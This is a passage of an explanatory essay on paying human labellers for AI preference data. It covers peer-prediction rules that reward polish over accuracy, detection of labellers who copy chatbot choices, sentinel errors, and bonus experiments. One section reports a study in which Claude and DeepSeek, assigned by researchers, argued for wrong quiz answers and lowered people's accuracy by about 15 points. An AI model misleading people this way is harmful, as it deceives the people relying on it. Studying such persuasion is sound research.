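Most earlier guarantees concern average pay, and may fail if the company pays a bonus only above a certain score or if labellers dislike risk. Under the Kendall tau rule, if a labeller's colleagues are honest, an honest ranking gives the labeller at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other ranking. As in the 2024 paper, labellers are assumed to form their impressions without effort, so the theorem does not cover a labeller who is deciding whether to make an effort. But in simulations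 and on the sushi data, pay tracked the quality of rankings more closely under the new rule than under the other rules tested, which should help to motivate effort.

The researchers also prove that no shared strategy pays more than honesty, as long as labellers can't use some outside ordering of the answers. For example, if everyone ranked answers in the order they appeared on the screen, they would agree perfectly. A company can prevent this by shuffling the order separately for each labeller. Shuffling doesn't stop labellers from ranking answers by polish or length, because those stay the same wherever an answer appears.

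*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, outlines a way to address effort and honesty together, under the same assumptions about preferences that reward models use. Their abstract for a 2025 workshop names three properties that a payment rule should have. Judging by their names, "uninformed equilibrium incompatibility" would rule out equilibria in which nobody looks at the answers, "ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility" would make honest reporting an equilibrium in some approximate or conditional sense, and "effort competitiveness" would reward effort. They propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties. No later version with the proofs seems to have appeared by December 2026.

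### When everyone sees the same polish

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that people can usually see more than one thing about an item. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. A student who reads an essay closely learns something about its quality, but one who only glances at it still learns its length, its formatting and roughly how many grammatical mistakes it has. Glancing takes almost no effort, and every student who does it sees the same things, so their grades will agree if they all grade by length.

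In the paracetamol pair, or any other conflict pair, a labeller's colleagues might not check the answers and might pick the polished one 80% of the time. A labeller with the same habit would then match a colleague in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of comparisons. A labeller who checks, and is right 90% of the time, would match in only 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%. Paying for agreement would therefore penalise the only labeller who checks.

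The next table adds ordinary pairs, in which the polished answer is also the accurate one. One pair in ten is a conflict pair, and the figures show how often a labeller agrees with a colleague.

| What the labeller does | Conflict pairs, colleagues don't check | All pairs, colleagues don't check | Conflict pairs, colleagues check | All pairs, colleagues check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the polished answer 80% of the time | 68% | 68% | 26% | 69% |
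| Always picks the polished answer | 80% | 80% | 10% | 82% |
| Checks, and is right 90% of the time | 26% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

A labeller whose colleagues don't check will match them most often by always picking the polished answer. Even if all the colleagues check, always picking the polished answer matches them as often as checking does, and it saves $1.50 a pair. No bonus, however large, therefore makes careful work by everyone an equilibrium in this example. It would be one if conflict pairs were more common. If they made up three pairs in ten, always picking the polished answer would match careful colleagues only 66% of the time, compared with 82% for checking.

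On a conflict pair, checking produces more matches than the 80% habit only if colleagues choose the accurate answer more than half the time. With these numbers, they would have to check at least 43% of conflict pairs. The accurate answer needs the same rate of checking to win a majority of the labels, so agreement pay reinforces whichever answer is already ahead. A few reliable people are no longer enough to make checking the better-paid choice. If one colleague in twenty always checks, a labeller who checks a conflict pair still matches only 29% of the time, compared with 66% for one who follows the habit.

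The incentive can also make an honest person misreport. A labeller who has looked up the dose, and expects 80% of colleagues to believe the invented trial, can expect to match a colleague 20% of the time by marking A and 80% by marking B. The company may therefore pay for the check and still receive the wrong label. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) makes the same point about experts, who lose money under earlier rules by giving an answer they expect non-experts to reject.

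Subtracting agreement across different pairs does not help, because polish varies from pair to pair just as accuracy does. The subtraction removes the whole score of someone who always marks the first answer, since they give the same response to every pair. But if the company shuffles the answers, someone who always picks the polished one marks the first answer half the time, as a careful labeller does, so the rule subtracts 0.5 from both. A group that always picks the polished answer then scores 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 on average, while a group that checks scores 0.32.

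Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't apply here because they assume that labellers who make no effort guess at random. The rules made for comparisons have the same weakness. Polish is as transitive as quality, so Ida, Jon and Kim could base their reports on it and collect the same kind of payment. Labellers who ranked answers by length would agree on every pair under the Kendall tau rule. Liu and Chen's formula would also mislead the company. On conflict pairs, colleagues with the 80% habit match 68% of the time, which the formula converts to 80% accuracy, although they are right only 20% of the time.

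Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can avoid this problem entirely if it uses only labellers' reports, without advance knowledge of how careful judgements are distributed. For each such rule, there are situations in which all labellers would be better off reporting a cue they can observe without effort than doing the work. Suppose the cue produces the same pattern of agreement between labellers as careful judgement would. Payment depends only on that pattern, so labellers earn the same either way, and using the cue saves them the effort of checking.

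The theorem shows that such situations exist, not that labellers usually end up in them. Gao and colleagues list three experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction, and one in which they settled on an uninformative equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that one of the encouraging results may be partly due to the large number of possible answers, which made it harder for people to coordinate. People giving preference labels usually have only two answers to choose from.

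Labellers can coordinate without talking to each other. *The Ordinal Annotation Game* (2026) models annotators who never see one another's labels and coordinate on what they expect the group to say. When one of two answers is fluent, confident and full of citations, it is easy to guess which one the group will choose.

### Asking for predictions, and checking some of the answers

One response is to exploit a difference between careful and careless labellers. Someone who has looked up the dose can probably guess what a hasty colleague would choose, but the colleague can't tell what a search would reveal. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* proposes asking people for their own judgement and, optionally, for a prediction of what someone who made less effort would say. In principle, this lets a payment rule distinguish information that took effort to find from information that didn't.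 The method depends on careful labellers knowing what the others think, and it adds work to every comparison. Shnayder and colleagues avoid rules that require predictions, partly because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

Gao and colleagues instead recommend comparing some labels with the judgement of a trusted expert. The company could pay for agreement on the remaining pairs or pay a flat rate for them. Gao and colleagues prove that, for the rules they examined, adding peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of expert checks needed.

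To see why, suppose that three pairs in ten are conflict pairs, and that the company pays $50 for each audited label that is right. A labeller who checks is right 90% of the time, and one who always picks the polished answer is right 70% of the time. With flat pay on the other pairs, the $1.50 check is worthwhile if the company audits at least

$1.50/($50 × (0.9 - 0.7)) = 15%

of labels. Now suppose it also pays $2 for each match on an unaudited pair. If everyone else picks the polished answer, someone who starts checking matches 66% of the time instead of 100%, and loses an average of $0.68 on each of those pairs. The company then has to audit about 20% of labels to make checking worthwhile. If everyone else already checks, agreement pay helps, and audits of about 12% are enough. So agreement pay makes it cheaper to keep a careful group careful but more expensive to change a careless one.

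Gao and colleagues compare how many audits two payment schemes need. Flat pay needs enough to make honest, careful work every labeller's best choice whatever the others do, while peer prediction needs enough to make it the equilibrium that pays everyone the most. Flat pay gives the stronger guarantee, and it requires no more audits than any of the peer-prediction rules they examined that need no advance knowledge. They report that a system of this kind worked well when they used it for peer grading in a large class over three years.

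Their comparison counts expert checks but not payments to labellers. That makes sense when the reward is a grade, but a company also has to pay the $50 bonuses. Random audits can also fail. If only one pair in ten were a conflict pair, always picking the polished answer would be right 90% of the time, the same as checking, so labellers would gain nothing from the extra work however many pairs the company audited at random. The company would have to make conflict pairs a larger share of its audits than they are of all pairs, as with known-answer items.

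Gao and colleagues also describe a peer-grading method, proposed by de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, that uses a few expert checks to score many people. Experts check the work of a small top group, which gives its members a reason to be careful. The organiser can therefore use their judgements to score the next group, and that group's judgements to score the one below. Under the theory's assumptions, honest work is the only equilibrium. But people must know which group they are in, and any mistakes shared by the top group would pass down to the others.

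### Paying for what a cue or an AI can't predict

A company can measure many surface cues itself, such as an answer's length, its number of citations and, with a language model, its tone. It could then pay labellers only for agreement that these cues don't explain.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) develop such a rule in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* for labellers who take a different shortcut and ask an AI system which answer to mark. They cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that up to 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models in a summarising task. Software that recognises machine-written prose can't detect a labeller who copies a chatbot's choice, because a click on "better" contains no text. Two labellers who consult the same chatbot will also usually agree with each other, so ordinary peer prediction would pay them well.

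Their rule changes one part of correlated agreement. The company first asks a language model to label the pairs. Then, when it subtracts two labellers' agreement on different pairs, it uses only pairs that the model labelled the same way. If everyone copies the model exactly, they agree as often on these different pairs as on the same pair, and score zero.

The same calculation works with polish in place of the AI's label. In the next table, one pair in ten is a conflict pair, and everyone in the group behaves the same way. Scores are in percentage points.

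| What everyone does | Plain agreement | Minus agreement on other pairs | Minus agreement on other pairs where the same answer is more polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always marks the first answer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the polished answer | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Picks the polished answer 80% of the time | 68 | 18 | 0 |
| Checks, and is right 90% of the time | 82 | 32 | 12 |

In the last column, only checking earns a bonus. About half of a careful labeller's score comes from the one pair in ten where the polished answer is wrong, which is where checking matters most. But careful labellers score much less than before, so the smallest bonus that covers a $1.50 check rises from $4.69 a point under plain agreement with coin-tossers to about $13 a point here, where a point means a full score of 100. It is also still an equilibrium for nobody to check, though labellers who don't check now earn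 only the base wage.

All of this relies on the company knowing which cue labellers use. If the company allows for length but labellers follow citations, part of the old problem returns. Zhang, Pang and colleagues state the requirement for AI copying. Once the company has taken its own model's label into account, the labels that workers get from their chatbots should give it no further information about the truth or about each other. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that this requirement generally did not hold. Even two responses from the same model had more in common than a third response from that model could explain.

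A weaker condition was met more often. It requires that, beyond what the company's model predicts, human labels agree with each other more than copied labels agree with human labels or with other copied labels. This was generally true when the company and the copiers used the same model, but often not when they used different ones. The condition is enough to protect against people who do some pairs honestly and copy or guess the others, but not against someone who forms a careful judgement and then blends it with the chatbot's, though few people would take that much trouble to cheat.

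The researchers then tried to detect copying in 10,461 real comparisons of AI answers, each labelled by two ordinary workers and two experts from Prolific. They replaced some of the labellers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common response. They measured detection by the chance that a randomly chosen real labeller would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 50% is no better than guessing.

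| Scoring method | Average over many mixtures of cheaters | Level exceeded in 90% of mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Correlated agreement | 70% | 43% |
| Estimated reliability of each labeller | 68% | 41% |
| Correlated agreement, allowing for GPT-4's label | 85% | 77% |

In their worst cases, the older methods tended to rank cheaters above real workers. The new rule had a smaller advantage on three datasets about offensive comments, and methods that estimate reliability often did better when none of the cheaters used AI. The company doesn't have to run its model on every pair, since labelling half of them was usually enough for the new rule to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

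No real labeller was paid by the rule, so these tests measure only detection. The cheaters who used AI copied GPT-4 on every question, and the company's model was also GPT-4. A labeller in 2026 can choose among many newer systems, and the company would have to guess which one. Even under the test's favourable conditions, a real labeller scored below a cheater in about 15% of such pairings. Zhang, Pang and colleagues point out that some of the low-scoring workers may have been cheating already, while others may have had harder questions.

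## Why careful checking costs more as models err less

Bonuses for correct labels and payments for agreement become less effective as models improve, because checking changes the label less often. Suppose a labeller carefully compares 40 pairs a day. If a hidden falsehood should reverse the choice in one pair in ten, they will find about four such pairs a day. If it should reverse the choice in only one pair in a thousand, they will find one about every 25 working days.

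In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem for anyone who reviews an AI system's work, and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a careful reviewer might give a company the best results, but rational managers may still not pay for one. They may accept occasional failures, delay adopting the AI, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people more engaged. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

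### The price of catching a rare error

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the argument. In their model, a worker receives an AI's output, which is wrong with probability p. The worker can submit it unchanged or spend some effort, e, looking for an error. Effort runs from 0 to 1 and costs the worker c(e). If there is an error, the worker catches and corrects it with probability q(e). The final output is therefore correct with probability

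1 - p(1 - q(e)).

A simple case has q(e) = e and a cost of e²/2, with the company paying a reward R for each correct item. The worker then chooses e to maximise

R(1 - p + pe) - e²/2.

More effort raises the worker's expected pay at the rate Rp and the cost at the rate e, so the worker stops at e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, which catches half the errors, the company has to pay R = 5 when p is 0.1 and R = 50 when p is 0.01.

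| AI's error rate | Effort if R = 5 | Errors left if R = 5 | R needed for an effort of 0.5 | Average pay per item at that R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0% | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 5 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% | 50 | 49.75 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 |

An effort of 0.5 costs the worker only 0.125 in every row. Nearly all of the pay in the last column is for items the AI had already got right.

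The third column suggests why a company might prefer a worse AI. If the reward stays at 5, cutting the AI's error rate from 20% to 10% raises the final error rate from zero to 5%, because the worker halves their effort.

The cost of careful checking also depends on whether workers can tell where errors are likely. Wharton reports that companies benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of items overall, but all its errors fall in one tenth of the items, which everyone can identify and where it is wrong 10% of the time. The company can pay R = 5 on those items alone and still catch half of all errors, for an average of 0.475 per item overall instead of 49.75.

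### Cleverer ways to pay for accuracy

Yin and colleagues prove two theorems about payments that depend only on accuracy. The first applies when pay is linear, meaning each additional correct item adds a fixed amount, and workers care only about average pay. Keeping effort above any given level then requires average pay of at least C/p, where the constant C depends on that level. Auditing only a random sample doesn't help, because the company must then pay more for each audited item.

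The second theorem covers almost any rule based on which items are correct, provided that getting another item right never lowers the pay. This includes known-answer items, pass marks and, in the model, payments for agreement. Average pay must then be at least

μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)),

where μ describes how much the worker values money and μ⁻¹ turns that value back into an amount. This grows far more slowly than 1/p, but still without limit. In the example above, with a worker who cares only about average pay, the minimum is 0.25 × ln(1/p), or about 0.58 when p is 0.1 and 1.15 when p is 0.01. If workers value money by its square root, the minimum grows with the square of the logarithm.

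The proof of the second theorem assumes that one pay rule has to sustain effort at every possible error rate. A company that knows the error rate p can pay less by designing a rule for that rate. Suppose p is 0.01, and the company pays 82 for a batch of 100 items if all 100 are correct, and nothing otherwise. A worker's best choice is an effort of 0.5 on each item. They then get paid 61% of the time, so average pay is about 0.50 per item, a hundredth of what linear pay costs.

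This makes the paradox less severe, but the company now has to know the right answers to 100 items to judge one batch. Workers who do what it wants also get nothing for 39% of their batches, and many would demand extra pay for that risk. If the AI improves until p is 0.001, the same contract produces an effort of only about 0.07, and the company needs batches of around 1,000 items to restore the old price. For any fixed batch size n, average pay per item must still grow at least in proportion to 1/(np).

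### Fines and deposits

Both theorems assume limited liability, meaning that payments can't fall below zero. Without that condition, the company could pay for careful checking cheaply even when errors are rare. With p at 0.01, it could pay 0.375 for each correct item and fine the worker about 49.6 for each wrong one. The difference between the two payments is still 50, so the worker still chooses an effort of 0.5. But average pay falls to 0.125, which exactly covers the cost of that effort.

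The fine has to grow as the AI improves, reaching nearly 500 when p is 0.001. Even at 0.01, a worker who does 1,000 items as the company wants will miss five errors on average, but about 13% of the time they will miss eight or more and owe the company money. The company could collect a deposit in advance, but the worker would need enough savings to pay it. The worker would also have to trust the company's answers, since one mistaken fine would cancel the pay for 132 correct items.

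### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel items, on which the AI's output is wrong on purpose and the company knows the right answer. The company mixes them in at random and pays a bonus, b, for each one the worker corrects. If a share ρ (rho) of items are sentinels, a worker in the simple case maximises

ρbe - e²/2,

and chooses e = ρb. With 5% sentinel items and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The worker catches half of the sentinels, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.25 per item. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in either calculation, so the company pays the same whether p is 0.1 or 0.0001.

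A worker who can't tell which items are sentinels searches all items equally hard. A company can create sentinels by inserting mistakes into the AI's output or by reusing mistakes that someone has already corrected. Either way, the company learns nothing new from those items, so 5% of the work serves only as an incentive.

Yin and colleagues tested the sentinel method on two statistical problems. One used a Pew Research Center survey to estimate how many Americans approved of the candidates' messages after the 2020 election. The other estimated how strongly a chemical change in proteins is associated with a lack of fixed structure. The method, combined with a way of choosing which items to send to workers, cost about 80% less than the alternatives for the same precision on the survey, and about 70% less on the proteins.

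These tests used simulated workers. A program caught each AI error with probability e, and effort followed the formula in the theory. The savings therefore depend on real people responding to bonuses in roughly the same way. In a further test, the simulated workers responded only 25 to 75% as strongly as the company expected, and the method still beat the alternatives. The researchers measured the precision of an estimate, not the quality of preference labels or of a model trained on them.

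### From AI suggestions to pairs of answers

Labellers who compare two answers usually have no AI suggestion to accept, so the theorems apply to them only by analogy. Picking the more polished answer corresponds to accepting the AI's output, and p becomes the share of pairs in which a hidden falsehood should reverse that choice (conflict pairs). If each answer independently has a 1% chance of containing a falsehood, and false answers are as likely as true ones to be the more polished, conflict pairs make up 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1%, of all pairs.

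Suppose a check costs the labeller $1.50, as before, and labellers who check are right 95% of the time. Those who don't check are also right on 95% of ordinary pairs, but on only 20% of conflict pairs. The next table compares a bonus for correct labels on a random 5% of pairs with a bonus on sentinel pairs that make up 5% of the work.

| Share of conflict pairs | Smallest bonus, random audits | Smallest bonus, sentinel pairs |
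|---|---|---|
| 10% | $400 | $40 |
| 1% | $4,000 | $40 |
| 0.1% | $40,000 | $40 |

The middle column rises so steeply because checking doesn't improve accuracy on ordinary pairs. If it raised accuracy on those from 90% to 95%, as in the earlier example, the bonus would rise from $250 to about $526 as conflict pairs fell from 10% to 1%, but it would never exceed $600, however rare they became. The paradox is therefore most serious when checking can't make labellers more accurate on ordinary pairs.

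In the model, a worker who misses an error always submits the AI's output. But a labeller choosing between two answers could pick the less polished one every time and collect every sentinel bonus without reading the facts. A company can prevent this by paying the same bonus on an equal number of ordinary pairs, where the polished answer is known to be correct. If the bonus is $40 and each kind makes up 5% of pairs, always picking the polished answer or always picking the plain one earns an average of $2 a pair in bonuses. A labeller who checks earns an average of $3.80, or $2.30 after the cost of checking.

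### What workers believe about the error rate

Yin and colleagues assume that workers know p, the AI's error rate. If they don't, pay for accuracy produces an effort of R times their estimate of p. For example, if a company pays R = 50 because its AI errs 1% of the time, a worker who thinks the rate is 0.2% will put in an effort of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, use a model in which workers divide limited time between projects and may misjudge how good the AI is. When workers judge the AI correctly, a better AI improves the combined results, because they can safely spend less time on each project and complete more of them. When they overestimate the AI, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a better AI makes the combined results worse. When they underestimate it, the results still improve, but more slowly.

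People may give an AI's answers too little weight or too much. Wharton describes a study by Alex Moehring and colleagues in which several hundred radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. On average they did about as well with the AI as without it, even though the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. A labeller who sees a confident answer with a citation could easily give it too much weight.

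Sentinel bonuses avoid much of this difficulty, because the worker needs to know only the bonus and the share of sentinels, and the company can announce both. Apart from their effect on pay, sentinels may also help people notice rare errors. The model assumes that a given effort catches the same proportion of errors however rare they are, but psychologists have found otherwise in visual search. A review of research on airport security, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do.

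Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried to counter this effect by planting extra targets. Students searched 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in a tenth of them. Adding 50 displays with a known target, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real targets without raising false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target and eye tracking, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to 75.6%. The students took part for course credit, so a bonus can't explain the improvement. The researchers attribute it to the students' impression that targets had become more common.

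### Sentinels that workers recognise

If workers can't be sure which items are sentinels, their effort depends on how likely they think it is that the current item is one. If they put this chance at 4% for an ordinary item instead of the true 5%, effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. When Yin and colleagues ran their survey simulation with beliefs 20% too low, the results were somewhat worse but still better than the alternatives.

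Airports have long used a similar system, threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and uses the results to monitor security officers. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers at a European airport rate 600 such images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% showed either a visual flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inserted into bags.

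The officers had just received an hour's training on these flaws and could take their time, so they may recognise fewer at work. But suppose labellers recognised 34% of sentinels and never mistook an ordinary item for one. Sentinels would then make up only about 3.4% of the items that looked ordinary, and effort on those items would fall to 0.34. Labellers would still correct 56% of all sentinels, because they would take full care over the ones they recognised. The company would see a better result than the 50% it had planned for, even though labellers were catching only about a third of the real errors. To bring effort on ordinary items back to 0.5, it would have to raise the bonus from 10 to about 15, and the average cost would double to 0.50 per item.

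### Invented mistakes and real ones

Even a natural-looking sentinel can train people to look for the wrong thing. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were of one kind, the students became better at finding that kind but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in the later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently planted target. Searching for letters is very different from checking facts, but labellers could develop a similar habit. If every sentinel contained an altered number, they might look up the paracetamol dose and never search for the 2019 trial.

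Errors that researchers plant may also be easier to catch than errors that models make. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation-checking tools, includes real references that researchers altered and references that language models made up. GPT-5.1 detected 85% of the altered references but only 66% of the made-up ones. The two kinds were often similar in superficial ways, such as title length, but the researchers had only 108 real-world examples, too few to establish that the two were equivalent. In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) likewise argue that a detector's score describes its performance on a particular kind of error and may not carry over to others. Both works concern automatic detectors, and people may struggle with different errors.

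Yin and colleagues accept that invented errors can be easier to correct than real ones. They argue that this does little harm if finding the error is most of the work and takes the same careful reading in both cases. A false dose might meet that condition if the labeller has to look up the correct one, but a dose of 60 grams would not, because many labellers would notice the error without checking.

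Using the AI's past mistakes as sentinels avoids the problem of realism, but these mistakes become scarce as the AI improves. If 1% of outputs are wrong, reviewers have to check about 100 to find one mistake. A company that wanted 500 sentinels for 10,000 items would need 50,000 checks. At $1.50 per check, that adds $7.50 to the cost of each item. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would add $75. The bonus no longer depends on p, but the cost of finding sentinels does. Showing each mistake to 50 labellers would cut these figures to $0.15 and $1.50, but workers may flag repeated items, as Hettiachchi and colleagues note.

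## What higher pay does not change

A sentinel bonus can keep labellers searching for rare errors, but they may still choose the wrong answer. The case for paying for accuracy assumes that better pay makes labellers put in more effort and that more effort makes their labels more accurate. Most theories of payment examine the first assumption and build the second into their models. Yin and colleagues, for instance, assume that a worker who tries harder catches more errors.

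### Three ways effort can affect accuracy

The more time a labeller spends on the paracetamol pair, the more likely they are to choose the accurate answer. A labeller who doesn't check might be right 20% of the time, and one who spends six minutes finding the official dose might be right 95% of the time.

For some pairs of answers, higher pay leaves labellers' accuracy near 50%. Suppose two answers disagree about whether a clinical trial used the right statistical test. A labeller with no training in statistics could read both for an hour and still be guessing.

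Accuracy can also stay below 50% however long labellers search. Suppose a false answer repeats a popular myth, most search results repeat it too, and the study that disproves it is behind a paywall. A labeller might then be right 30% of the time, whether they search for one minute or twenty.

If the company pays $10 for a correct label, six minutes of checking adds $7.50 to a labeller's expected pay on the paracetamol pair and nothing on the other two. But labellers can't see the graph, so someone who expects a search to help will do it for the bonus, and the company then pays for extra minutes that don't improve the label. With the myth, 70% of labellers would choose the false answer after looking it up. Monitoring their browsing wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would have checked diligently, and the reward model would score the false answer about 0.85 higher than the true one.

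### Which tasks respond to bonuses

Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. Workers who earned more also thought the work was worth more, so the extra money may not have felt like a reason to try harder.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) investigated why bonuses had improved quality in some studies but not others. They gave Mechanical Turk workers four tasks for a base payment of $0.50 and offered some of them a $1 bonus for good work.

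| Task | Requirement for the bonus | Effect of the bonus | Did workers who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 20 spelling mistakes in an article | Find 75% of the mistakes other workers found | 1.3 more mistakes found | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes per minute |
| Say whether each of 20 pairs of images is identical | 80% correct | More correct answers | Yes, by 0.17 answers per minute |
| Copy out handwritten text | 90% of words correct | No significant effect | No |
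| Transcribe speech in heavy accents | 80%, 85% or 90% of words correct | No significant effect | No |

The bonus helped only on the two tasks where workers who took longer did better. When transcribing handwriting, workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of words right, so they had little room to improve. When transcribing speech, they got only 75.4% right, and the bonus still made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers had reached the limit of their ability. If so, more effort would not improve their transcriptions, even though their accuracy was well above chance. The link between time and accuracy is only a correlation, because workers chose how long to spend, and those who took longer may have differed in other ways.

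The size of the bonus mattered too. On the spelling task, a bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect, and workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. Ho and colleagues think bonus size explains some earlier failures. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, for example, compared fourteen incentive schemes, but its bonuses were only $0.03 on top of $0.30. Workers in that experiment were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating their peers' answers, but rewarding that would be dangerous on a conflict pair. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the size of the bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort, but changing the bonus from one task to the next affected both. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that experiment was four times the base payment, and that no group worked without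 a bonus.

Ho and colleagues also found that giving everyone an extra $1 worked as well as the bonus on the spelling task, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. They think this is because workers on fixed pay still fear that the customer will reject poor work. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. Higher fixed pay may therefore have given workers more to lose. It also cost $1.50 per worker, compared with an average of $0.97 when the extra dollar depended on performance.

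Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial with fixed pay before offering a bonus, to see whether people who take longer do better work. A company could do this with known-answer items, but it would have to plot conflict pairs separately, because labellers are already right on most ordinary pairs without checking. A graph of all pairs together could look almost flat even if checking greatly improved accuracy on conflict pairs. None of the experiments described here offered an accuracy bonus to a randomly chosen group of preference labellers and compared their labels with everyone else's, so it remains uncertain how much such a bonus would improve preference labels.

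### A month's income for the right answer

The bonuses in these experiments may have been too small. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) tested much larger ones on 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Depending on their group, students could earn nothing for correct answers, a standard laboratory payment, or a hundred times that payment, which was more than a month's income.

The students worked on problems that people often get wrong in predictable ways. Some tested for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, or base-rate neglect, in which people judge how likely something is without allowing for how common it is. The others tempted students to give the first answer that came to mind, or required them to work out what would follow if something were true.

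Students took 40% longer to answer when the stakes were highest, so higher pay did increase effort. But their performance improved very slightly or not at all, and the higher stakes did not come close to removing the bias on any of the problems. The largest improvements came from students relying less on their intuitions, which is mildly encouraging for conflict pairs, where a labeller's first impression is the problem. A labeller can also look up a dose, whereas more thinking may not help someone who doesn't know how to solve a probability problem.

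Pay may matter less than who does the work. Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues found that crowds of Mechanical Turk workers with better reputations scored higher on IQ questions, but that scores did not rise steadily with pay.

### Quiz takers and a persuasive AI

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation closer to reading a confident false answer. The researchers recruited 888 people in the United States to take a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some took it alone, while others chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

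| Quiz taker's partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, so Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. In a follow-up with a different mix of questions, the model DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. People followed the AI to wrong answers even though the most accurate quiz takers won £10, twice the fee for taking part. But only 50 of the 708 people with a partner could win, so the prize was worth about £0.71 per person on average. No group took the quiz without a prize, so the experiment can't show how much the prize helped.

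Quiz takers had at least two minutes to discuss each question with their partner, but the researchers banned web searches. This made the quiz takers similar to a labeller who reads both answers closely without opening a source. Extra time mostly gives such a labeller longer with the misleading text. The quiz takers' average accuracy still stayed above chance, unlike that of the paid evaluators in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments.

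With experience, quiz takers became somewhat less likely to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question. People who had confidently seen through one of its false arguments followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% for others. A labeller who has caught one invented trial may likewise trust the next citation less, regardless of the bonus.

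### Paying people to say they are not sure

If labellers can't find the right answer, a company might at least pay them not to guess. Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule for this in *Double or Nothing*. Labellers can answer each question or mark it "I'm not sure", and the company hides some questions with known answers among the rest. It also chooses a confidence threshold, T. The rule is meant to get labellers to answer when they think their chance of being right is above T, and to skip the question otherwise.

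The bonus starts at a fixed amount, and for each known-answer item the company multiplies it by 1/T for a correct answer, 1 for "not sure" and 0 for a wrong answer. If T is one half, each correct answer doubles the bonus and any wrong answer reduces it to zero, which explains the paper's title. For a choice between two answers, T has to be higher than one half, because nobody should think their preferred answer has less than an even chance of being right.

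Suppose T is 0.8, there are three known-answer items, and the company will pay at most $10. The starting amount is then $10 × 0.8³, or $5.12.

| Result on the three known-answer items | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three "not sure" | $5.12 |
| One correct, two "not sure" | $6.40 |
| Two correct, one "not sure" | $8.00 |
| Three correct | $10.00 |
| Any wrong answer | $0 |

If a labeller has one item right, has marked another "not sure", and is 70% confident about the third, answering the third gives an expected bonus of 0.7 × $8.00, or $5.60, which is less than the $6.40 for marking it "not sure". At 90% confidence, answering is worth $7.20. In general, if the other items leave the bonus at X, answering is worth pX/T to a labeller with confidence p, which is more than X only when p is greater than T.

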